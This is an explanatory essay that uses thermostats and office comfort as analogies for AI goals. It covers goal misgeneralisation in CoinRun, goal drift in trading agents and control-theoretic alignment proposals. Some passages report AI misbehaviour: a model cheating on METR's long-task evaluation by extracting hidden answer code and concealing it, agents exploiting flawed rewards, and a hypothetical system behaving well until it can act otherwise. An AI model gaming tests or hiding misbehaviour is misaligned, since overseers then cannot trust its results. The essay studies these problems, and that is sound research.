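The sign of the PMV indicates whether people are likely to feel warm or cool, but people don't always want to feel neutral. In the tropical, arid and continental climates in the database, the fewest complaints came from people who felt slightly cool. A controller that added heat in those offices in response to a vote of −1 would have moved most people away from what they liked. The PMV is also a doubtful measure of the size of the error, because a PMV of 2 is twice as far from neutral as a PMV of 1, but the formula gives it three times as many dissatisfied people.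 Honesty and accident risk also lack a natural unit, which makes them hard to use as targets for people.

The average vote can also be neutral when everyone is uncomfortable. Suppose half the staff sit by cold windows and vote −2, while the other half sit over radiators and vote +2. The mean vote is 0, so the formula predicts that 5% are dissatisfied, but all of them are dissatisfied by Fanger's definition, which includes anyone who votes −2 or +2.

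People would prefer different temperatures even if they all sat in the same spot. *Personal comfort models* (Kim, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment in which people's preferred temperatures had a standard deviation of 2.6 °C under otherwise identical conditions. If preferences follow a bell curve and each person accepts anything within 2 °C of their favourite, the best single temperature will satisfy only 56% of them. To satisfy 80%, the usual aim of the standards, people would have to accept anything within 3.3 °C. Neither temperature readings nor Fanger's equations determine how to combine the occupants' wishes, so "comfortable" has no definite meaning for a shared room until someone chooses a rule, such as pleasing as many people as possible or sparing anyone from being very cold.

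Kim and colleagues instead tried to predict what each person wants. They gave 38 workers in a Californian office chairs with built-in heating and cooling, and recorded how each worker used them between April and October 2016. Three times a day, the workers reported in a survey whether they wanted to be warmer, cooler or neither. Kim and colleagues trained a separate model for each worker on these records and on data about the room and the weather. These models predicted the survey answers with a median accuracy of 0.73. The PMV and another standard model reached 0.51, only slightly better than guessing.

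This approach suits a controller partly because a survey answer of "warmer" or "cooler" gives the direction of the error as the occupant sees it, whether or not the occupant feels neutral. The chairs also reduce the need for a compromise, since each worker can adjust a small zone without affecting anyone else. However, the evidence comes from one building in a mild climate, and a model trained on one worker's habits may be useless for the next person to sit at that desk.

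### A good place to work

An owner who asks for a good place to work cares about more than temperature. Staff also want quiet, daylight, clean air, reasonable hours and decent colleagues. Opening a window may let in traffic noise and a draught along with fresh air, and there is no equation for weighing noise against temperature. The table compares the three targets.

| | 21 °C | Thermal comfort | A good place to work |
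|---|---|---|---|
| What one can measure | The temperature itself | A proxy, such as the PMV or a survey | Several proxies, such as sick days, resignations and survey scores |
| States that satisfy it | Any room at 21 °C | Many mixtures of temperature, air speed, clothing and activity | Lively or silent offices, large or small, warm or cool |
| Error | So many degrees too warm or too cold | A distance from neutral, which may point the wrong way | No agreed unit or direction |
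| Disagreement | About the thermometer, if at all | About which temperature is best | Also about what matters and whose view counts |
| New situations | The target still applies | Some fall outside the index | The target may need a new interpretation |

Staff who disagree about how warm a room should be at least agree that the dispute is about warmth. When they rate their workplace in a survey, they may be judging different things. One employee may think a good workplace is one where people talk all day, while another thinks it is one where nobody does. Averaging their answers combines ratings of different things as if they were ratings of the same thing.

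Definitions of comfort can fail in new situations because people write them with certain cases in mind. The ISO standard covers healthy men and women in moderate and mainly steady indoor conditions, and refers users to other documents for people with disabilities. The PMV can misjudge even a healthy worker in a heated chair, because none of its six inputs describes a seat that warms the body directly. With the air at 17 °C, the worker could be comfortable even though, by the index, the room would be too cool.

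"A good place to work" doesn't fail in this way, but only because it never specified much. When many employees began working from home, one owner might have concluded that it was best for them to leave the building half empty, while another might have wanted to make it attractive enough to bring them back. Both decisions would have been consistent with the original instruction, which didn't specify whether employees should work in the building.

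### Rewarding the percentage

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it for the purpose of control. The usual short version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Suppose it is 10 °C outside and the office staff sit at their desks in winter clothes (1 clo). With the office at 21 °C, the PPD is 5%. The owner offers the building manager a bonus for cutting the gas bill, provided the PPD stays below 10%. At 18 °C, the building would lose 27% less heat, because the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature would fall from 11 degrees to 8. But the PMV would be −0.77 and the PPD 17%, so the manager would not get the bonus.

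The clothing figure, however, is an estimate that the manager types into a computer. If he enters 1.3 clo instead of 1, the PMV at 18 °C becomes −0.32, the reported PPD rises only from 5% to 7%, and he gets his bonus. The PPD for the clothes people are actually wearing rises from 5% to 17%. Before the bonus, nobody had a reason to enter the wrong number, so the PPD was useful as a rough guide, but afterwards it mostly reflects what the manager typed.

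Checking the clothing figure would stop this trick, but the problem can arise without dishonesty. Suppose a program looks for the cheapest way to run the building with a PPD below 10%. It finds ten settings for which the formula gives 9%, but the true share of dissatisfied people ranges from 5% to 30%, with an average of 17%. If the settings that leave more people cold also use less gas, the program will choose the one with 30%. The formula underestimates dissatisfaction by eight percentage points on average across the ten settings, and by 21 points for the one the program picks. The harder the program searches for savings, the more likely it is to find a setting that meets the proxy but not the real objective. AI systems can exploit a flawed reward in a similar way.

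A thermometer can be abused in the same way, as in the story of the nitroglycerin worker and the cold tap. But in an office, the gap between the temperature at the sensor and the temperature of the room is small and easy to check with a second thermometer. The gap is usually wider for a more abstract target, and no instrument can check a condition of mind like comfort in this way. The closest alternative is to survey people, but a manager who wants a good result can send the survey on a mild day.

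### Adjusting the dial by complaint

Despite these difficulties, caretakers followed instructions as vague as "keep people comfortable" long before Fanger. A caretaker can start at 21 °C, wait for someone to object, and change the setting. The caretaker doesn't need a definition of comfort as long as people can tell whether they would like the room warmer or cooler.

Suppose five people share a room and prefer 19, 21, 22, 23 and 26 °C. Each asks for more heat when the room is below their preferred temperature and for less when it is above. The caretaker moves the dial half a degree at a time in the direction more of them want. At 20 °C, four people want it warmer and one wants it cooler, so the dial goes up. It stops at 22 °C, where two people want it warmer and two want it cooler.

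Nobody wrote down 22 °C, so it is an implicit target. The procedure also combines the five preferences in a particular way, by finding their median. If the person who likes 26 °C came to want 30 °C, the dial would stay where it was. If the caretaker had listened to whoever complained most loudly, the room would have ended up at a different temperature. A vague instruction therefore still requires someone to choose how to weigh people's wishes, and that person may not notice they are making a choice.

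The field data partly support this approach. Cheung and colleagues suggest that people accepted many of the rooms the model classified as cool because they could adapt, for instance by putting on more clothes. The PMV was least accurate in homes, at 25%, and they think this may be because people have more ways to adjust things there. People may also have lowered their expectations, which would make the votes more favourable without making anyone warmer. Kim and colleagues mention a study in which a thermostat controlled using personal comfort models reduced average airflow by 12% while keeping people at least as comfortable.

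A vague objective can be an advantage. A caretaker told to keep people comfortable can respond sensibly to a heatwave, a heated chair or an employee with a fever, whereas one told to keep the PMV between −0.5 and 0.5 has to wait for a new rule. But a vague objective also weakens the owner's oversight, because it is harder to prove that the caretaker has failed.

Correction also depends on people noticing an error, reporting it, and getting a response before the error does much harm. People who resigned because the office was freezing no longer complain, so a drop in complaints may wrongly suggest that the heating is fine. A new employee may not dare to speak up. A faulty boiler can fill a room with carbon monoxide, which has no colour or smell, while everyone in it feels comfortably warm, so the building also needs an alarm that goes off at a set concentration.

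## The goals of trained AI agents

The owner of an office can ask a caretaker to keep people comfortable because the caretaker already knows a good deal about people and comfort. Engineers who want an AI agent, a program that chooses a series of actions such as moves in a game or commands on a computer, must first produce one that can do the job, usually by training a neural network. "The agent's goal" can therefore mean at least four things:

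- what the designers want the agent to do
- the reward or score that the training procedure uses
- the instruction that someone gives the finished agent
- what the finished agent steers towards

Any two of these can differ in a trained agent. They hardly differ in a thermostat, which involves no training. The householder wants 20 °C and sets the dial to 20 °C, and the room settles at that temperature.

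In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, a program scores the results, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. The reward shapes the network from outside, much as natural selection shaped *E. coli*. Training doesn't copy the scoring rule into the network, and the finished agent can run without receiving any reward. A flawed reward can lead to bad behaviour, as the building manager's bonus did, but an agent can also end up steering towards the wrong thing when the reward is exactly what its designers wanted.

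### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated CoinRun levels. The character always started on the left, and the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points.

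They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still handled enemies and obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In the training levels, an agent would have earned the same reward by pursuing any of at least three objectives: getting the coin, reaching the wall, or going as far right as possible. The scoring program checked for the coin, but it would have given the same scores if it had checked for the wall, so more training on such levels could not have favoured one objective over another. Which objective an agent learns then depends on what is easiest for that kind of network to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that rely on simpler features than the real objective or give more frequent signs of progress.

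The agents' test scores can overstate how much they pursue the coin, because any agent that runs to the right will often hit it by accident. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), found that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while an agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. The standard agent therefore closed only about 8% of the gap between ignoring the coin and always getting it, and even that may only reflect dying or getting stuck less often. An agent that the researchers trained by a different method got the coin in 71.70% of levels, closing about 36% of the gap.

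When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, far more agents behaved correctly in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere in a level. But in a maze where an agent had learnt to look for cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped using the corner as a guide. Designers also have to know which objectives to separate, since they wouldn't think of moving the coin unless they suspected that the agent might be trying to reach the wall.

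### Coin, wall or right

Moving the coin showed that the agent wasn't trying to reach it, but the goals "reach the wall" and "go right" would still have produced the same behaviour. To tell these goals apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

This is surprising given how the agent learnt. Its network has two parts: an "actor", which chooses the moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues found that the estimates were highest when the character was at the wall, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. An actor aiming for the highest estimates would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. This one went right, although the designers wanted it to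 get the coin. A researcher who had found the critic's estimates inside the network might well have named the wrong goal.

Agents in other tests learned other proxies for their objectives. One agent earned its reward by finding a yellow line in a maze. When the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, although it could use only half of them, before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed how many it was carrying.

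In such cases, which Langosco and colleagues call "goal misgeneralisation", the agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but appears to pursue the wrong objective. These agents scored badly on the reward they were trained on, whereas an agent that exploits a flawed reward scores highly on it. To define "pursue" precisely, Langosco and colleagues used a method from Orseau and colleagues that compares explaining behaviour by an objective with explaining it by a mechanical rule. They tested it on artificial paths through a grid. Paths that led efficiently to where the goal used to be had a probability above 99.9% of coming from an agent, while paths that wandered when the starting point changed had a probability of about 7%. Because they constructed the paths themselves, the test shows only that the definition sorts clear cases correctly. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in richer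 settings such as CoinRun.

### What counts as completing the task

Many newer agents are language models, networks that first learn to predict text and then receive further training. They can act by running commands or using other software. Anyone can redirect such an agent by typing a new instruction, or prompt, much as they would turn a thermostat's dial, but an instruction like "complete this task" is more open to interpretation than a temperature setting.

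In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. It used the 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate.

The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the time horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards the attempts with cheating, the horizon is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If cheating counts as success, the horizon is over 270 hours.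 METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly affect an agent's measured success rate. Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves three, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if we count cheating as failure, 60% if we discard the five tasks where it cheated, and 80% if we count cheating as success. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the agent's 50% horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

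The three figures describe the same behaviour but differ in what they count as completing the task. For a programming task with hidden tests, completing it could mean writing a program that works or passing the tests. An honest solution does both, just as reaching the end of a training level in CoinRun also meant reaching the coin. Cheating passes the tests without producing a working program, so any score has to favour one meaning over the other. Discarding the attempts that involve cheating can also skew the score, because the tasks on which a model cheats may be unusual. In METR's evaluation, discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

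The model might have misunderstood what METR wanted. METR believes that prompts and the wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats. If one more sentence in the instructions stopped the cheating, that would suggest the instructions had been incomplete. But METR's definition also covers strategies that a task ruled out, and METR noted that the model concealed misbehaviour, which is hard to explain as an innocent mistake. The cheating still doesn't show that the model has a lasting aim of getting high scores. If its training rewarded passing tests, it may have learnt many separate ways of passing them without a single objective connecting them.

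### The prompt as a reference

Other research measures how far an agent departs over time from the goal in its prompt. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) calls this departure "goal drift". In its experiments, language models managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instruction an agent receives before anything else, told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Some stocks suited one goal and some the other. News articles and emails then pressed the agent towards the goal it had not been given, without directly ordering it to change.

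The researchers also ran each agent without any pressure as a baseline. If an agent put 80% of its budget into the right stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its drift was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. In control terms, the prompt supplies the reference and drift is the error. However, the researchers calculate this error, and the agent need not compute it itself.

Because the score compares each run with a baseline run, an agent that misread its instructions in the same way in both would have a drift of zero. The score also counts any move in the right direction as zero before averaging, so random variation alone can produce drift. If pairs of runs differed at random by 0.1, up as often as down, the average drift would be 0.05 even if the pressure had no effect.

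These flaws are too small to explain the main results. Drift in the four models ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the prompt simply stated the goal of maximising profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to minimise emissions. Telling the agent that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal", and to ignore the other completely, reduced drift substantially.

In a harder test, the agent was told to pursue profit for a while as a means of reducing emissions later, and then to switch back to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept investing new money correctly even after 64 simulated quarters of pursuing profit, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from its goal after 16. The agents were worse at selling the stocks they already held than at choosing new ones.

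Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents drifted because the prompt was so far back in the text. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token (a word or piece of a word), most of the drift disappeared. But when they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random sentences, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were partly continuing the pattern of their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

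If this is right, the prompt resembles the tap of the bath more than the dial of a thermostat, because the prompt and the record of the agent's past actions both influence what the agent does, just as the tap and the drain both affect the water level. Arike and colleagues studied only goals given in prompts, so their results don't show whether goals that a model acquires in training would drift in the same way.

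### Drift from another agent's record

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. These showed no drift over 30 quarters of pressure, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then gave each model the record of a run in which the older GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and had it continue the run. Several models drifted too, including Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the experiments.

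Menon and colleagues scored drift without a baseline. For a fully invested fund, their score is the share of money in the wrong stocks, so an agent that always misplaced 20% would score 0.2. Using this score, they found that, for some models, some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions, which serve as the agent's reference. An earlier prompt told the agent to use its whole budget but didn't make clear that this included money already in stocks. After they clarified this, GPT-5-mini followed its goal perfectly, which it had not done before.

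After a change of goal, other agents put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones, although their instructions were explicitly to use the total budget. In the older experiment, agents that drifted more were also more likely to name the wrong goal when asked. The newer results show that an agent can identify its target correctly without being able to steer to it.

Sometimes it isn't clear which instruction should be the reference. Menon and colleagues gave agents a system prompt with the goal of profit, followed by a user message with the goal of low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time, while both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly followed the user. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more closely than the Gemini models did, yet the Gemini models drifted less in other tests.

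A second simulation shows that drift is not always bad. An agent had to order the queue in an emergency room, and the system prompt told it to see insured patients first. Messages and deaths during the simulation put pressure on it to see the sickest patients first. Drift scores measure only departure from the prompt, so most of the newer models scored well by continuing to put insured patients ahead of sicker ones. A hospital might want an agent to follow its prompt, but the designers of the underlying model might have wanted it to object to this one.

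One remedy is to add a second controller. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a steering agent that watches another agent and corrects it when it drifts. Drift is hard to detect because it builds up from actions that each look reasonable. The steering agent is also trained by reinforcement learning, so it could learn to pursue a proxy for what its designers wanted.

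### Search and steering

The central question of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is whether a trained agent contains its goal. None of the experiments above required an answer to that question. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through options, such as plans, for those that score highly on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A training procedure qualifies because it searches through possible settings of the network. The trained network may also qualify, which would make it a "mesa-optimizer", and its objective may then differ from the one used in training.

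By this definition, a thermostat is not an optimizer, because it represents its target on the dial but doesn't compare alternative plans. The software that computed the spacecraft's minimum-fuel trajectory is an optimizer, because it does both. It is unclear whether the CoinRun agent is one, and Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski objects that this definition leaves out too much. He distinguishes two ways of hitting a small target. A selection process can try many options, discard the bad ones and output the best. A controller, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, takes only one path, and each action affects what it can do next. The missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and calculate its corrections from a formula. Since it never searches, it has no goal in the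 sense Hubinger and colleagues require, even though it pursues aircraft effectively.

Demski groups plants with thermostats. Plants achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings without any apparent explicit target. A chess program combines both processes, because it examines many possible moves but can play each game only once, and everyone would agree that it is an optimizer. Demski thinks systems start to resemble agents somewhere before this point.

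Demski presents the distinction as a rough one and suggests that it may separate two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of system. It still matters for safety, because a system that searches could find a plan that nobody had seen it use, such as behaving well until it has the chance to do something else. A system that only steers might also do severe harm, but not through such a plan. Demski adds that nobody yet understands these systems well enough to be confident about this.

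Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's essay *Control* (2022) makes fewer assumptions. It asks what determines the direction in which a mind pushes the world, without assuming that the mind's values, or anything else in the mind, must "represent" that direction. Benson-Tilsen also points out that one could replace an agent's objective and leave its decision-making machinery intact. The new agent would produce completely different outcomes but think in similar ways, so the machinery also controls the agent's behaviour, determining the size of the agent's effect while the objective determines its direction.

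In a comment on the essay, Kennaway replied that the direction comes from the reference values of the mind's control systems. He contrasted control with an avalanche, which destroys a village in its path but wouldn't veer towards one it was about to miss. Benson-Tilsen answered that this helps only if we can look at a mind and find the reference, the comparison and the choice of action. We would also have to explain where the reference comes from and in what "language" the mind states it. The question of language matters in practice for the CoinRun agent, because "coin", "wall" and "right" all described the same place in every training level.

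### Goals inside language models

Researchers have begun to look for such references inside language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied an agent that moves around a grid. Small programs called probes, trained to read the network's internal activity, recovered the agent's position, the goal's location and several planned moves.

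However, a probe may read information that the system does not use to guide its behaviour. In the house with a perfect thermostat, for example, one can infer the outdoor temperature from the furnace's heating effect, but the thermostat never uses that temperature. A stronger test is to change the supposed representation and check whether the behaviour changes with it.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) studied models that write computer programs. A long program has intermediate steps, or sub-goals, such as merging two halves of a list. The researchers identified attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of a text to another, whose output encodes the upcoming step. This encoding could trigger the same step in a different programming language, where the model has to write quite different words, so it represents the step more abstractly than any particular piece of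 code. A probe could also use the encoding to describe the step in plain English.

These results count against Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion that networks don't encode goals directly. Their experiment looked for goals in the fixed weights of very small networks, whereas this one examined what a language model's components did during a task. The encoding also resembles an explicit target, in that researchers can locate it and use it to redirect the model. But it specifies the next step in a program, and that step may last only a few lines. A model could represent every such step without representing any overall objective or searching through alternatives.

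Rajcic and Søgaard mention another possibility, drawn from research on mice in which brain cells tracked the animals' progress through a task, whatever the goal was. An agent might similarly track its progress in familiar kinds of task without representing the outcome it was heading for.

### When conditions change

Hubinger's and Demski's accounts are easiest to compare in situations that differ from training. The table shows how each account applies to a game like CoinRun.

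| Change | Search for a represented objective | Steering without either |
|---|---|---|
| The coin moves | The agent goes for whatever objective it represents, which may be the coin or the wall | The agent does what worked in levels that looked similar |
| The only way right begins with an unfamiliar detour to the left | It takes the detour, if its model of the game is good enough to reveal it | It probably gets stuck |
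| The left and right buttons swap, and the agent can see the effect | It uses the other button | It presses the same button as before, unless training included such swaps |
| An engineer wants it to pursue something else | The engineer can replace the objective and keep the agent's skills | There is no separate objective to replace, so the agent may need retraining |

The published results don't show which of these columns CoinRun belongs in, because an agent that ran past the coin might have been searching for ways to go right or might just have learnt to run right. In one situation described in the follow-up study, the standard agent stayed stuck while the agent with the other kind of training went back for the coin. This is slight evidence that the standard agent was steering, but an agent that searched with a poor model of the game could also get stuck.

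Success in a new situation wouldn't prove that an agent searches. A thermostat still works in weather it has never been exposed to, and sufficiently varied training could teach a steering system to handle detours and swapped buttons. Success with many unrelated kinds of unexpected change would be better evidence, since training is unlikely to have taught the agent a suitable response to each one.

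Menon and colleagues tried something like the last row of the table on language models. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they rewrote its system prompt to ask for low emissions and left the rest of the record unchanged. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, because the record of earlier quarters outweighed the new prompt. A version of Sonnet that reasons before it acts was much better at switching.

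The models that failed to switch may not have registered the new prompt, or they may have registered it and still pursued profit. A probe like the one in the programming study might help distinguish these explanations. If the model's internal activity still encoded profit after the change, the new prompt had not reset its target. If it encoded low emissions while the agent kept buying for profit, the model would contain the right target, but something else would be controlling the agent's purchases.

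## Two accounts of AI built on control theory

The experiments on trained agents borrowed one or two ideas from control theory, such as a reference or an error. Two recent papers use control theory to describe the whole problem of keeping AI under human control. Elija Perrier starts from the mathematics of optimal control. Ze Shen Chin and three colleagues begin by asking whether people can still choose goals and achieve them.

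### From chips to society

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Perrier objects that many existing results are observations about particular models, which makes them hard to generalise or compare, and that researchers lack a shared map of where in an AI system each safety measure acts. Perrier proposes the ten-layer "Alignment Control Stack" as that map.

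| Layer | Something to measure | Something to change | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical infrastructure | Chip temperature | Clock speed | Reliable hardware |
| 2. System software | Memory use | A program's memory limit | Fair sharing and containment |
| 3. AI framework | Size of training updates | A cap on that size | Stable computation |
| 4. Model architecture | Number of weights | Which connections to remove | Capacity to learn the task |
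| 5. Training process | Errors on new data | Training data, or the function to minimise | Good performance on the task |
| 6. Behavioural output | Toxicity score | A filter on answers | Useful and harmless answers |
| 7. Interpretability | Accuracy of explanations | An internal component | An understandable model |
| 8. Preference and reward | People's ratings of answers | The reward in further training | Agreement with human values |
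| 9. Multi-agent and social | How often agents cooperate | Rules and incentives | Good collective results |
| 10. Societal impact | Jobs, inequality, public trust | Laws and audits | Well-being, justice and sustainability |

Lower layers affect higher ones, so bad training data at layer 5 can defeat a good filter at layer 6. Corrections go the other way. If regulators find harm at layer 10, developers may have to change the data at layer 5. Perrier wants each layer to come with a guarantee, such as a range of states it will stay within, so that the designers of the next layer can treat it as a well-understood plant.

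The stack is useful because anyone who places a safety measure on it has to state what the measure senses and what it changes. But the aims become much more abstract towards the bottom of the table. A manufacturer can specify a chip's maximum temperature in degrees, but there is no unit for measuring justice. Perrier acknowledges the "profound difficulty" of specifying human values at layer 8, and describes the controls at layer 10 as mostly human institutions.

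### A target for the weights and a target for the score

A small worked example connects layers 5 and 6. At layer 5, the state w is the list of all the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each training step subtracts an update u and adds some random noise:

new w = w − u + noise.

At layer 6, a score y measures the model's behaviour. It is a weighted sum of the network's weights, plus more noise. (The score of a real network is not so simple, and Perrier offers this only as a toy model.)

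Each layer has a target. For a single weight, the cost at layer 5 is

Q(w − w*)² + Ru²,

where w* is the target weight, Q is the penalty for being away from it and R is the penalty for large updates. At layer 6, the score should stay close to a target y*, for which Perrier's example is a toxicity score no higher than some limit.

The control law in the paper is u = −Kw, which doesn't contain the target weight w*. With Q = 1 and R = 2, Perrier's equations give K = −1/2, so each update halves the weight. Suppose w* is 3 and the weight starts at 4. Without noise, it goes to 2, 1, 0.5 and on towards zero, where the cost is 9 per step. The law that minimises the stated cost is u = −K(w − w*), which halves the distance to the target. The weight then goes to 3.5, 3.25 and on towards 3, and the cost falls towards zero.

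Perrier appears to have mistakenly set the state equal to w. The standard formula drives the state to zero, so the state has to be w − w*, which is an easy correction. Checking against Kalman's rule that the input must depend on the desired state as well as the present one would have revealed the mistake.

Perrier then combines the two layers under one cost function, which penalises both the distance between y and y* and the size of the weights. The cost function no longer includes the target w*, and neither target appears in the resulting control law. Even a correct solution would generally miss y*, leaving a permanent error as Watt's governor does. For example, with one weight equal to the score, a y* of 3 and a penalty of 0.5w², the cost is lowest when the score is 2.

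Nobody could supply w* before training. For a large model it would be a list of billions of numbers, and anyone who had the list could load it into the network and skip the training. The list also isn't unique, since engineers can reorder a network's internal units without changing what it computes. The most realistic source of w* is an earlier version of the model that people have tested and liked, but they must have judged that version by some other standard. Developers already do something similar when they penalise a model for departing too far from a reference model's outputs, a method Perrier includes at layer 8.

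A company or a regulator could supply y*, because it is a single number. However, the toxicity score is only a proxy for toxicity, usually the output of another program. Using a limit as the target y* also causes a problem, because the controller penalizes scores below the target as well as above it. If y* is set to a limit of 0.10, a score of 0 has the same squared error as a score of 0.20, so the controller would make a harmless model more toxic. Penalizing only scores above the limit would solve this, but the penalty would no longer be quadratic, so Perrier's formulas would not apply.

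The two targets also differ in abstraction. If a network had two weights and the score were their sum, weights of 1 and 2 would meet a target of 3, but so would 3 and 0, or 100 and −97. A target for the score is therefore easy to state but allows very different networks, while a target for the weights allows only one, which nobody knows how to specify. Training and alignment research mostly try to find good weights from a description of good behaviour, and the example assumes that someone has already done this.

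The combined controller estimates the same two weights from the score with a Kalman filter, a standard method for inferring a hidden state from noisy readings. However many readings it had, the filter could not distinguish weights of 1 and 2 from weights of 3 and 0. If noise affects each weight independently, the equation for the filter's steady setting has no solution. This is the counterpart of Kalman's example of two rooms with one valve, where one input could not set two temperatures separately. Developers can read a network's weights directly, so this difficulty arises in the example but not in real training.

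### An uncertain plant and an uncertain aim

Perrier gives two replies to the objection that a precise objective invites Goodhart's law. The first is that the objection applies to every method that optimises something, which is true but doesn't make control theory any safer. The second is that control theory has tools for coping with uncertain models and with adversaries, and that these tools can account for attempts to exploit a flawed specification.

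The main such tool is robust control, which chooses the input whose worst possible result is least bad. In Perrier's summary of the mathematics, the controller minimises a penalty while a disturbance or an opponent maximises it. Suppose it is 10 °C outside, we want a room to be at 20 °C, and each unit of heat warms the room by between half a degree and one degree, depending on how leaky the walls are. The best choice is 13.3 units, which puts the room between 16.7 and 23.3 °C, at most 3.3 degrees off.

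That guarantee allows for uncertainty about the walls, but it assumes the target is 20 °C. If the occupants want 24 °C, the room could be more than seven degrees too cold. We can extend the method by treating their preferred temperature as uncertain too. If it could be anywhere from 18 to 22 °C, 13.3 units is still the best choice, and the largest possible error is 5.3 degrees. Perrier does mention that formal control can handle uncertainty about the cost function.

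The extension works for the room because we could list every temperature the occupants might want. With a more abstract objective, the list may leave out something people care about, and AI systems tend to exploit such omissions. But a very long list can contain both an objective and its exact opposite. Any gain on one is then an equal loss on the other, so the system does best in the worst case by having no effect. Armstrong and Mindermann's results show that watching people's behaviour is not enough to remove the opposite from the list.

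Worst-case methods also look for events that raise the stated cost, but a system that exploits a flawed objective keeps that cost low. The building manager who entered warmer clothing than people were wearing lowered the predicted dissatisfaction, so by the formula nothing had gone wrong.

Perrier's reply works for a proxy with a known margin of error. If a toxicity score is never more than 0.03 too low, developers can meet a limit of 0.10 by keeping the score below 0.07. But they need a better measure of toxicity to find that margin, and it must still hold after training has favoured answers whose toxicity the scoring program underestimates.

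*Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025) makes a related proposal for recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve themselves or their successors. The post argues that a good starting point won't be enough for systems that keep learning, so developers will have to keep correcting them. One reader objected that nobody can plot a path to "good values" and then steer along it, and called control theory "a framework at best". This objection may ask for too much, since a caretaker who adjusts the heating in response to complaints has no such path either. But the caretaker relies on people noticing what is wrong, and it is less clear that people could do this for a system whose work they can't follow.

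### Choosing goals and achieving them

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe that people who warn about losing control of AI often don't define control. They define it as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. By this definition, we don't control a fair lottery, because we can't reliably win it, or the sunrise, because it happens whatever we do.

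Chin and colleagues call whoever sets the goal the "entity" and whatever pursues it the "system". A delivery company is an entity, and its system includes lorries, drivers and schedules. Each driver is also an entity, with a smaller system and some goals of their own. An entity can be a group with no clear boundary, such as the world's mathematicians. Chin and colleagues would also count an AI as an entity if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed.

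An entity needs four things to be in control:

- It can set goals, and change them when circumstances change.
- Its system has a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- The system has "requisite variety", a term from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, meaning enough power, speed and range of responses to counteract disturbances.
- The goals of the system's parts are sufficiently aligned with the entity's own.

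Goals form a hierarchy, with ideals at the top, followed by strategic, tactical and operational goals. A goal's level depends on whose point of view is taken. Hiring one driver is routine for a company but may be a major decision for the driver. Losing control at a low level need not matter. If a lorry breaks down, for example, the company can send another. But a traveller who refuses to leave a blocked road may miss a flight and lose the whole holiday.

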